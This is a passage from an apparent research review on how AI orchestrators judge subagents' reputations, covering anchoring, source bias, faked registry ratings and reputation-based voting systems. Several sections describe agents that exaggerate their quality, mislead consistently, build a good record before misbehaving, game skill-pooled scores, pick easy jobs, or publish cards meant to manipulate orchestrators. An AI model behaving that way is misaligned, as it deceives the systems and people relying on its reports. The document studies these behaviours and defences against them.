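| Model | Bought a wasteful test (of 32) | Skipped a worthwhile test (of 42) | Chose the more informative action (of 15) |
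|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 | 0 |

Of the 108 wasteful tests, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free. The others had some value, but less than they cost. In one scenario, a test of a junior team member cost 0.30 and lowered later costs by only 0.046, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. All but one of the wasteful tests were of the collaborator who would stay, who was the more sensible one to test because the results would remain relevant.

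An orchestrator can be willing to test agents without being skilled at learning about them. In seven pairs of matched scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a worthwhile audit every time but never chose the more informative way of dividing the work. In one scenario, it reserved routes from two advisers instead of relying on one. Reserving both had a slightly lower immediate cost (1.837 against 1.860) but would reveal only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser would have shown whether that adviser was right, and this information would have reduced the total expected cost from 9.282 to 8.681.

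An orchestrator in the shop can make the same mistake. If two writers work on one repair together and the tests pass, the orchestrator learns little about either writer. Giving them separate repairs might be a little riskier today but would improve its later choices.

Supplying the exact posterior probabilities seemed to help Qwen3.8 27B most and had mixed results for GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen's fully correct scenarios rose from 12 to 20 out of 24. But only two of its eight improved decisions replaced a valid but wrong choice. The other six replaced invalid responses, so they are weak evidence that better probabilities led to better judgement.

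UCB scores, by contrast, eliminated lock-in for Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks and models differ, but one likely reason is that a UCB score already includes the value of learning, so the model can simply choose the option with the highest score. With a posterior probability, the model must still work out what it would lose and learn by taking each action.

### How checking changes after a failure

An orchestrator can also get evidence by checking a teammate's work, and can check less as the teammate's record improves. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this in a four-agent game. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes if someone submits all four answers correctly. An agent can rely on a teammate's answer without seeing it or pay one coin to solve that puzzle itself. An agent that makes a wrong submission dies, and if nobody submits in a round, the game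 eliminates an agent at random.

Three of the agents ran on the model being tested. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could control when it was wrong. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with the same model without memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game in games where the scripted teammate was right.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in the first game only |
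|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Four models reduced their checks by about 60% to 85% when the teammate was always right. One early mistake cancelled this reduction for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though ten correct games followed, but did not change the number of checks Sonnet 4.6 made. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reaction looks excessive for a teammate that was right in ten of eleven games. It would be more reasonable if the model expected any teammate to be nearly perfect at simple arithmetic, since even one mistake would then be a bad sign.

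The models also checked more when a teammate made mistakes after a good start. When the teammate was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.9.

Models differed in whom they checked after a mistake. After one early mistake, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the unreliable teammate's puzzle, compared with 7% without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. The share hardly changed for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which spread their checks over the whole team. Spreading checks is wasteful when one agent caused the failure, unless the orchestrator can't tell which one.

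More checking did not make the agents more likely to survive. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most checks in the games with scripted mistakes, and its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Nearly all of its deaths came from rounds where nobody submitted an answer. The game heavily penalizes delay, so this result applies best to jobs with deadlines. The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of mistakes.

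The timing of mistakes also mattered. Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate's puzzle after mistakes in the first two games, but only 24% after mistakes in games one and five. For Opus 4.6, the shares were 53% and 37%. A simple count of successes and failures would treat the two patterns alike, and a forgetting factor would give the later mistake more weight, so neither explains the difference.

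Chen suggests that two mistakes in a row make a teammate look more clearly unreliable. Selective feedback may also contribute, because agents can only infer a teammate's mistake from a conflicting answer or a failed submission. After three good games, they may have been checking less and so been more likely to miss the second mistake.

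## Is sticking to a label a bias or sound use of prior knowledge?

An orchestrator that keeps choosing a well-known agent despite poor results may be anchoring, or letting something it saw first influence its judgement more than the information warrants. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants saw the wheel stop at 10 or 65, judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) gives the median estimates as 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

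The estimates differed by 20 points and the numbers on the wheel by 55, a ratio of 0.36 that is called the anchoring index. If an estimate is a weighted average of the number on the wheel and what the person already knew, the index is the weight of the number. A rating has the weight n/(n + m) in the update formula, so the participants in effect weighted the wheel and their own knowledge in a ratio of four observations to seven. The right weight for the wheel was zero, because it had nothing to do with the United Nations.

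A reputation usually contains information. If the 65 had come from an old atlas, moving towards it would have been sensible. Similarly, a well-supported rating can rightly outweigh a few bad results, so an orchestrator that sticks to a label isn't necessarily biased.

### How people revise their trust in advisers

Research on advice-taking is closer to delegation than the wheel is, because advice is usually informative. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice and how much they would pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They formed views of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

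The low weight people give to advice may be partly reasonable, since they know the reasons for their own opinions but often not the adviser's. Similarly, an orchestrator that receives only a subagent's summary has access to its own reasoning but may not have access to the subagent's.

Losing trust faster than gaining it can also be sound. If good advisers are right 95% of the time and poor ones 60%, a correct answer favours the view that the adviser is good by only 1.6 to 1, because poor advisers are usually right too. A mistake favours the view that the adviser is poor by 8 to 1. One mistake therefore cancels four or five correct answers, whereas a simple count would give a mistake and a correct answer equal weight.

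### Tests that separate bias from sound updating

An experimenter has to change something that should matter to one kind of judge and not to the other.

| Change | If the label works as prior knowledge | If the label works as an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the labels are random | The pull disappears | The pull remains |
| Add observed jobs | The pull shrinks in proportion to n/(n + m) | The pull shrinks more slowly, or not at all |
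| Show the label after the results instead of before | The estimate stays the same | The estimate changes |
| Put the same work under another label | Belief changes only by as much as the difference in reliability warrants | The work itself looks better or worse |

Adding jobs to an agent's record helps distinguish bias from sound use of prior knowledge only if the experimenter compares the orchestrator's estimates at more than one record length. Suppose an orchestrator sees the same record for two agents, one rated 0.9 and the other 0.5, and both ratings have a prior strength of 20, meaning each counts as much as 20 observed jobs. Its two estimates should differ by 0.27 after 10 jobs, 0.13 after 40 and 0.07 after 100. A difference of 0.27 after 10 jobs doesn't by itself show whether the orchestrator is biased. If the difference is still 0.27 after 100 jobs, the rating would have to count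 as much as 200 jobs, so no single prior strength fits both results.

Order shouldn't matter, because the update formula gives the same estimate either way, unless the order shows which results are more recent.

The test with identical work needs the most care, since a sound judge also believes the same answer more readily from a better source. Suppose a check fails 90% of bad repairs and 10% of good ones, and a repair fails it. If 90% of the writer's repairs are good, this one still has a 50% chance of being good, compared with 10% if only half are. That difference is legitimate, but if the orchestrator also treats the failed check as weaker evidence because a trusted agent wrote the repair, say 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, it counts the agent's reputation twice and arrives at 75%.

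The experiments below had language models estimate quantities, grade texts, and choose news, hotels or products. None of them involved delegation, so they apply to orchestrators only by analogy. The delegation experiments show persistent preferences, such as GPT-5.5's preference for its sibling model, but the orchestrator wasn't told that the names were uninformative, so these experiments can't show how much of the preference was bias.

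### Random numbers and random labels

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked eleven models for quantities such as the weight of a pelican, after an irrelevant sentence with a number in it. One such sentence described a slot machine that had stopped on 114. These sentences clearly changed the answers to 67.5% of the questions for the tiny Llama-3.2-1B, 12.8% for GPT-4o and 5% for Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode. The measure ignores direction, so some answers may have moved away from the number.

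The stronger models changed their answers more often when the number was in the question itself, such as one asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. GPT-4o then showed anchoring on 36.7% of questions and Qwen3-235B on 33.3%. This is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who asks about 2,500 fjords may seem to know roughly how many there are.

Valencia-Clavijo adapted the wheel experiment for six small, old models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and measured the probability each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift was 7.17 points, compared with 20 in the human experiment. The models and the human participants answered different questions, so the smaller shift doesn't show that these models anchor less than people.

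Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the number contributed to the log-probability of the answers. The method removes the number from the prompt and averages the resulting change over all eight combinations of the other three parts being present or absent. This measure often disagreed with how the answers moved. GPT-Neo-125M's answers usually moved towards the higher number, although the higher number had a smaller measured contribution than the lower one. The two measures can disagree because the contribution is an average over all 101 answers. A number that made every answer more likely by the same factor would have a large contribution but cause no anchoring.

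*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) has the best-designed comparison for the question of labels. Jhang gave models the same number, labelled either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. Estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved towards the number when it was labelled random, while the small Qwen3-8B had an anchoring index of about 0.95. However, GPT-6.1 Sol could often answer correctly without a number, so it had little need for one.

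Jhang also asked models which of two everyday options was better for a person. Some prompts described one option as the status quo or the preselected default and said it had been chosen by chance. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended one option. The random labels had no confirmed effect in the models formally tested, whereas the advice shifted every model's answers by more than five percentage points. This pattern fits sound use of labels, although the test could have missed small effects.

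Current models can also weigh a prior correctly when the prompt states all the numbers. In one of Jhang's examples, a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of people without the condition. The correct probability after a positive result is 8.3%, 50% or 79.4%, depending on whether 1%, 10% or 30% of people have the condition. The models' direct answers to such problems were close to the correct ones. An orchestrator's task is harder because a subagent's reputation doesn't come with a number for how strong the prior should be.

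### Where anchoring happens inside a model

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the pathways inside four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters through which a random number in the prompt affects the answer. They ran each question once after a sentence with a slot-machine number and once with Xs in place of the number. They ranked the connections between each model's components by their estimated contribution to the difference between the two runs. To check the ranking, they kept the top connections at their values from the run without the number, set everything else to its values from the run with the number, and measured how much of the effect disappeared.

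Low and high numbers took much the same route through the model. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and a ranking of connections based on one worked almost as well for the other. Rankings transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so a fix that targets particular connections might stop working after further training.

Owusu and colleagues didn't study reputations. If an agent's rating affected a model through the same connections as a slot-machine number, that would be a reason to suspect anchoring, but it wouldn't prove it. A model might use the same connections for all numbers and still give the informative ones the right weight.

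### Earlier scores shown to AI judges

An orchestrator that accepts or rejects a repair acts as a judge, so experiments on AI judges are the closest analogy. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having them grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts presented the text as a revision and included a supposed score from an earlier attempt, which was actually a random number below the pass mark.

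Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average when they saw such a score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's grades fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. The average drop was 0.05 points for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. Judges may therefore be less affected by such scores in work like the shop's repairs, but there were only five texts of each kind.

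The judges didn't know the scores were random, so they could reasonably have treated a low one as evidence. But a judge that does so should lower its grade more after seeing a 1.0 than a 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the value of the earlier score made almost no difference. On one summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score added about 0.27 to the new grade. The prompts also included an attempt number, which may explain part of the drop.

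Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes. An earlier classifier had put 222 of them in the wrong class. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. It had good reason to give the old label a lot of weight, because it was no more accurate than the earlier classifier. On its own, GPT-4.1 classified 49% of all the messages correctly, compared with about 50% for the earlier classifier. Relying on the old label lowered accuracy here because every label that GPT-4.1 saw was wrong.

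### The same content from a different source

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of a fictional person. The researchers measured the probability of each answer without sources, then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the probabilities changed. Eleven models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. Nothing in the tables could settle the disagreement, so relying on the source was reasonable if official sources are more accurate.

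The models were much worse at judging how much evidence they had. When Schuster and colleagues printed a social media account's table twice, answers moved by 30 percentage points on average, and every model preferred that account to the government. When two different accounts backed a table that appeared only once, answers moved by 6 points. The models were thus swayed more by a repeated copy, which adds no evidence, than by a second account, which can. By analogy, an orchestrator could give undeserved weight to a subagent's report if its harness shows the report once in a log and again in a summary.

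*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani et al., 2026) reports signs of both sound judgement and bias in twelve models that chose between items with the same content but different sources. The models chose papers attributed to the medical journal NEJM 96% of the time on health topics but only 19% of the time on computer vision. A good prior should depend on the subject in this way. But the models often treated a news outlet's age differently from its founding year, which no belief about the outlet can justify, since both give the same information. GPT-4.1-nano was also inconsistent about Associated Press Fact Check, choosing it 80% of the time under its name and 53% under its X handle.

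Khan and colleagues also used real news about 3,855 events, with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each. When they swapped the outlets' names among the articles, the models' choices shifted noticeably with the names. The shift alone doesn't prove bias, because an outlet's name can be evidence of an article's accuracy that isn't available from the text.

The effect also appears when agents search the live web. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied twelve models that searched for products, hotels and research papers. They took pairs of items that met the same requirements and swapped the displayed sources. In shopping, models chose an item 19 to 65 percentage points more often under a source they preferred than under one they avoided.

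A preferred source could outweigh a visible shortcoming. Song and colleagues looked at cases where the agent chose only one of two items and one item met one requirement fewer. The agent chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source. It did so 2% of the time when the sources were reversed, and 19% when it had no clear preference between them. The agent may be able to infer something about delivery or returns from a shop's name that a search result omits, but to justify choosing the worse item, that information would have to matter more than a requirement the user had stated.

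Song and colleagues also showed how training can create such a preference. They trained three small models to pick the better of two products from shops with invented names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. When it had the better product in half of the training pairs, they chose it about half the time. The preference accurately reflected the training data, but the models also applied it when neither product was better.

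### Which countermeasures worked?

Telling a model to ignore a label is the easiest remedy, but the results are mostly poor. Khan and colleagues' instruction not to favour any news source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Song and colleagues told five models that a product's web address had no relation to its price, and the models' choices changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. That instruction ruled out only one reason to prefer a shop, so the remaining preference wasn't necessarily irrational.

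Kapetanovic and colleagues warned GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores. On the one summary they tested, the earlier score lowered the grade by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. But the warning raised grades in general, so it brought the average grade with the earlier score shown from 3.82 to 4.04, closer to the 4.25 that GPT-4.1 gave with neither the score nor the warning. The warning worked better on the 219 messages that the earlier classifier had got right. Without the warning, showing a false label lowered accuracy on these messages from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the false label was shown.

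Reasoning has mixed results too. The two reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested showed the least anchoring overall, on 22% and 25% of questions, but GPT-4o was close at 27%. Asking GPT-4.1 to analyse the summary step by step increased the effect of the earlier score from 0.43 to 0.63 points, mainly because grades given without the earlier score went up.

Jhang tested another popular remedy, asking for five estimates with weights and taking their average. It lowered Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. It also reduced the informed adviser's influence on gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A method that reduces the influence of good advice as well as random numbers makes a model less responsive without necessarily making it less biased.

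Supplying the missing facts weakened some models' preference for a source much more than others'. When Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both products, Tulu-3-8B chose the preferred source 59.3% of the time, down from 87.6%, but Qwen3.5-27B still chose it 93.6% of the time, down from 96.4%. For an orchestrator, the equivalent of the price would be a subagent's measured success rate on the kind of job being delegated.

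Training can be more selective. Schuster and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. Correcting the repetition error while keeping the prior about sources is a better goal than removing all influence of the source.

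Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant scores out of the prompt. This is good advice for a label that predicts nothing, but hiding an accurate reputation would remove useful information along with the bias.

### Looking for confirmation

A judge can also protect a belief by choosing tests that are unlikely to disprove it. In a 1960 study, Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, which was only that the numbers increase. Participants proposed other triples and learned whether each one fitted. The six people whose first announced rule was correct had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

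Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran a similar game with eleven model setups, all now old. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games and mostly proposed triples that agreed with their guesses. Prompts that encouraged them to try opposites or consider two complementary rules raised the reasoning models' average success rate from 42% to 56%. Switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its success rate from 33% to 41% even though its ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so confirmation-seeking was not the whole problem.

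Wason's game has no advisers, labels or trusted sources, so it can't show that models protect an agent's reputation, but it suggests when an orchestrator's testing habits would matter. Testing triples that fit the usual guess doesn't reveal the error, because the true rule is broader than the guess. If someone thinks the rule is "increasing even numbers", every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule. An orchestrator's belief that an agent can do every repair is too broad, so any ordinary job may disprove it. The belief that only this agent can do the repairs is too narrow, like the guess about even numbers, so giving the agent more work will never disprove it.

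## When does a reputation mislead?

An orchestrator can weigh a reputation correctly and still choose badly, because the reputation may be a poor summary of the agent's work. A reputation can mislead in four ways even when every recorded result is true.

A single score hides differences between skills. Suppose writer D has completed 86 of 90 layout changes but only 4 of 10 payment repairs, for an overall score of 0.90. Writer E has completed 45 of 60 layout changes and 34 of 40 payment repairs, for an overall score of 0.79. An orchestrator that goes by the overall score gives the next payment repair to D, which has completed 40% of its past repairs, instead of E, which has completed 85%.

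An agent can also earn a high score by doing mostly easy jobs. Suppose writer F completes 95% of easy repairs and 40% of hard ones, while writer G completes 98% and 70%. If F does 90 easy repairs and 10 hard ones, it will score about 0.90. If G does 20 easy and 80 hard, it will score about 0.76, even though it is better at both kinds. Tomašev and colleagues worry about agents that choose easy work on purpose, but an orchestrator that saves money by sending its simple jobs to a cheap agent creates the same distortion.

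A new agent has no score. If an orchestrator considers only agents rated above 0.8, a newcomer never gets the jobs that would earn it a rating. Every newcomer could instead start with a neutral score of 0.5, but then an agent whose record has fallen to 0.3 would do better under a new name. A low starting score removes that incentive but puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

Finally, a score can be out of date because the agent's underlying model has changed. Suppose an agent scores 0.90 over 200 jobs, and its maker then switches to a cheaper model that gets only 60% right. A simple average takes another 200 jobs to fall to 0.75. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, which gives older results less weight, the score drops below 0.75 after about seven jobs. But forgetting also makes the score noisier, so it would typically be off by about 0.07 even if the agent never changed.

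### One score or one per skill?

Separate scores for each skill would fix the choice between D and E, but they leave less evidence behind each score. Xia and Wang studied a compromise in which a skill borrows evidence from other skills. Let nⱼ be the number of jobs observed from an agent in skill j, and oⱼ its average result in them. The agent's estimate for skill k is

(Σⱼ Wₖⱼ nⱼ oⱼ) / (Σⱼ Wₖⱼ nⱼ)

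The sums run over all skills, and Wₖⱼ is the weight the orchestrator gives a job in skill j when estimating skill k. Jobs in skill k always have weight 1. If all other weights are 0, there is no pooling, and D's estimate for payment repairs is 0.40. If they are all 1, the agent has one global score, and D's estimate is 0.90.

Between these extremes, the orchestrator gives jobs in related skills a weight β between 0 and 1. If it treats layout and payments as related and sets β to 0.1, D's 90 layout changes count as nine payment repairs. D's estimate rises from 0.40 to (4 + 8.6)/(10 + 9), or 0.66, while E's becomes 0.84, so E gets the repair. D's estimate rises this much because even a small weight matters when the record in the related skill is much longer than the direct one.

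Xia and Wang compared the three approaches in simulations with 12 agents and four skills. They measured routing regret, the average shortfall in true ability compared with choosing the best agent for every skill. Borrowing helped most when the agents differed a lot, the orchestrator had few results per skill, and agents that did well in one skill tended to do well in related ones. With very different agents and a single result per agent and skill, borrowing lowered regret to 0.107, from 0.176 without pooling.

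Separate scores for each skill worked about as well as borrowing across skills when there were plenty of results, and a global score was enough when the agents were similar. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing at a fixed weight made choices slightly worse, but setting the weights according to the measured correlation between skills avoided this loss.

There was less to gain with real agents. Xia and Wang used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps for tasks such as making payments or playing music. The 14 agents combined several harnesses with four models, all now old. The best single agent averaged 0.743 over 168 tasks. Choosing the best agent for each of the seven apps would have raised the average by 0.041, to 0.784. Choosing the best agent for each task would have raised it to 0.933, so choosing by app would have achieved only about a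 fifth of the possible gain.

Even the gain of 0.041 may be partly luck, because Xia and Wang picked each app's best agent and scored it on the same runs. With 14 agents and about 24 tasks per app, some agents will lead by chance. The gain was 0.059 to 0.089 when they split the tasks by difficulty, which left 9 to 12 tasks per app, and only 0.010 on a separate set of 380 harder tasks, with about 48 per app. They attribute this pattern to differences in how closely the skills were correlated, but luck would also produce it, because chance has less effect when there are more tasks per app.

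### When borrowed evidence is exploited

Borrowing allows good results in one skill to raise an agent's score in another, and a dishonest participant can exploit this to win work that its agent can't do. When Xia and Wang tested this exploit on two closely correlated AppWorld skills, routing regret rose from 0 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 would mean replacing a perfect agent with a useless one. The exploit also reduced the measured benefit of using skill-by-skill scores from 0.19 to −0.06, so an operator relying on that measurement would have wrongly concluded that the scores weren't worth using.

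The safeguard is to lend an agent no evidence for a skill until it has at least one direct result in that skill. This brought regret back to 0 when the dishonest agent had no direct results, and it preserved the benefit for honest agents. It doesn't fully protect against an agent that has some direct results, but it makes the exploit much harder. Basing the weights on measured correlations did not help, because the two skills really were correlated.

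The safeguard also disadvantages honest agents. An agent with an excellent record in one payment app starts as a newcomer when it first tries another. A carefully checked trial job would give it a direct result there. The method also assumes that a program can check every outcome, which is realistic for payments and code but not for summaries or translations, where a reputation has to rely on somebody's opinion.

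### Ratings with no work behind them

Opinions can come from people or agents that never used the service. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) examined this in ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains. The standard has separate registries for identities, feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. Nobody had deployed the third on the main networks by May 2026, so prospective clients could consult only feedback.

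| Blockchain | Registered agents | With a valid file and a working address | Reviewers that appeared to be coordinated fakes | Rated agents with no feedback left without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

A feedback record can include proof that the reviewer paid for a job, but this is optional, and few records have any verifiable link to real work. The scores aren't comparable because each has a free-form tag, such as "uptime" or "successRate". A high average may mean only that the agent is usually online. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation at less than six cents on every network.

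*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer payments between agents, reports that a single top rating was enough to lift the typical rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. The update formula would be harder to move, since from a uniform prior one success gives an estimate of 0.67, and reaching 0.90 takes eight successes without a failure. But this offers little protection if all eight can be faked. *AgentValve* also notes that the registry doesn't limit how much a client can lose by trusting a score, which is a good reason to cap the money at stake separately.

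Most of the registered agents were placeholders, so these figures come from a young, speculative market. They are weak evidence about ratings inside a company, where the operator knows who submitted each rating.

### What a claim or a signature proves

Choosing a subagent by its own claims can be worse than choosing at random. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten subagents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality honestly, and three exaggerated it by 0.35 to 0.45, so their claims ranked highest. Choosing the subagent with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality.

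How well it works to follow subagents' claims depends on how many of them exaggerate and by how much. Prakash tried 36 combinations of these two factors. Following the claims was worse than random choice in 10 of them, mostly when at least 30% of the subagents were dishonest and exaggerated substantially. In the others, following the claims could still be better than random choice, but it never did as well as choosing by true quality.

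A small test with real models adds little evidence. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku that claimed the highest quality but was restricted to answers of one or two sentences. Over ten reasoning tasks, choosing models by their claims earned an average grade of 8.90 out of 10, and choosing at random earned 9.30. But always choosing Sonnet, the best model, also earned 9.30, so the test could not show any benefit from accurate information. Sonnet also graded the answers, including its own.

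The simulated orchestrator did badly because it took every claim at face value. If it had given unsupported claims a prior strength of zero, it would have done no worse than choosing at random, and it could then have learned from results. Makers' claims didn't help the orchestrators in DecisionBench find the best subagent either.

Prakash proposes labelling each quality score by its source: the subagent itself, the system's own observations, a trusted issuer or an external benchmark. An externally tested 0.85 should count for more than a self-reported 0.95. These labels are a sensible way to set prior strengths, but they only record where a score came from. In the simulation, the "attested" scores were the true ones, whereas a real issuer can be careless, dishonest or out of date.

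A cryptographic signature verifies only a statement's source and wording, so it doesn't solve this problem. That verification is still useful, because a record is worthless if another agent can present it as its own. But if a reviewer's maker signs the claim "finds 95% of bugs", the orchestrator learns only that the maker made it. If a testing group signs the statement "found 41 of 50 planted bugs", the evidence is better because of the test, but it still may not apply to the model now running. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also note that a publisher can validly sign a card written to manipulate the orchestrators that read it.

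Signatures are similarly limited when subagents delegate further. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the agent in the middle should check the work it delegated and sign a report for the original orchestrator. The orchestrator then depends on how well that agent checks. Mao and colleagues directly tested whether vouching for identities makes an orchestrator's decisions safer.

### Combining reputation with direct experience

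Several designs try to limit these faults by combining what others report with what an agent has seen for itself. In the system that Li and colleagues built, an agent's counts of a peer's good and bad messages, g and b, both start at 1. After each new message, the agent updates them:

g ← λg + s and b ← λb + (1 − s)

Here s is 1 if the message was good and 0 if it was bad, and λ is a forgetting factor. The agent can then add the counts of a witness, another agent that has dealt with the same peer:

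g ← g + ωg′ and b ← b + ωb′

The witness's counts are g′ and b′, and ω is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose the shop's orchestrator has seen three successes and seven failures from a writer, and ignores forgetting. Its counts are 4 and 8, which give an estimate of 0.33. If a witness reports 45 good results and 5 bad ones, and ω is 0.1, both counts become 8.5 and the estimate rises to 0.50.

The agent accepts a report only if it trusts the witness or if the report is close to its own estimate. The report in this example differs from the orchestrator's own estimate by about four times their combined uncertainty, so under most settings the orchestrator would reject it unless it already trusted the witness. This rule protects against false reports, but it also discards honest ones that could correct a mistaken view. The formula also adds the witness's whole count each time, so asking the same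 witness twice counts the same jobs twice.

Reputation helped more when more agents were instructed to mislead. On MMLU, it raised accuracy by 4 percentage points with one misleading agent in a group of five, 15 points with two, and about 50 with three. These agents misled consistently, which makes them the easiest kind to catch from a record.

An agent that behaves well until it has a good reputation, then misbehaves, is harder to catch. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for this case, which combines ten agents' answers to the same question. In one example, three agents with excellent histories give the centre of a circle as (3, 1), while the other seven correctly give (3, −1). If a system weights votes only by past performance, the three can outvote the seven.

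MiniRep therefore adjusts each agent's historical weight according to its current answer:

new weight = historical weight × e^(3(q − m) − 8r)

An answer's quality, q, is a score from 0 to 1 based on its agreement with other answers and a small model's estimate of whether it is correct. The median quality of the current answers is m, and r measures signs of manipulation. An answer whose quality is 0.3 below the median keeps about 41% of its agent's historical weight, even with no sign of manipulation. If the system blocks an answer as suspicious, r is at least 0.9 and the answer keeps less than a thousandth of that weight.

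After the group's answer is final, the system updates each agent's history. Its long-term quality after n answers is

(12 × 0.30 + sum of the n quality scores) / (12 + n)

This is the earlier update formula with a rating of 0.30 and a prior strength of 12. MiniRep also tracks recent quality, which falls faster than it recovers. It limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model to avoid counting similar agents as independent. Three equally weighted copies count as 1.11 agents.

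Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with three simple voting methods and four other reputation systems, using 100 tasks of each kind. In the attacked runs, three of the ten agents were malicious. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Task | Honest agents: best alternative | Honest agents: MiniRep | Under attack: best alternative | Under attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
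| Programming | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

MiniRep was clearly better only in mathematics. Its advantage there may come from checking current answers rather than from reputation, because the other systems received the same quality scores only after they had combined the answers. Comparing the alternatives to MiniRep with each other gives clearer evidence of what history adds. An equal vote did best among them on three of the four measures when all the agents were honest, but a reputation system did best on all four under attack. Li and colleagues' results follow the same pattern.

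An orchestrator can't easily copy MiniRep's check on current answers. If only one writer repairs the discount code, the orchestrator has no other repairs to compare with it, so it has to assign the same repair to other writers or rely on tests.

Besides ledgers and signed credentials, Tomašev and colleagues discuss scoring agents on how they work. These scores would reward clear, sound reasoning and compliance with safety rules. They could show when an agent succeeded by luck despite a careless method, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

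The designs deal with the four faults in different ways:

| Design | Differences between skills | Easy jobs | New agents | Changed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger of jobs | Visible if entries describe the task | Visible if entries include difficulty | No help | Visible if entries name the model version |
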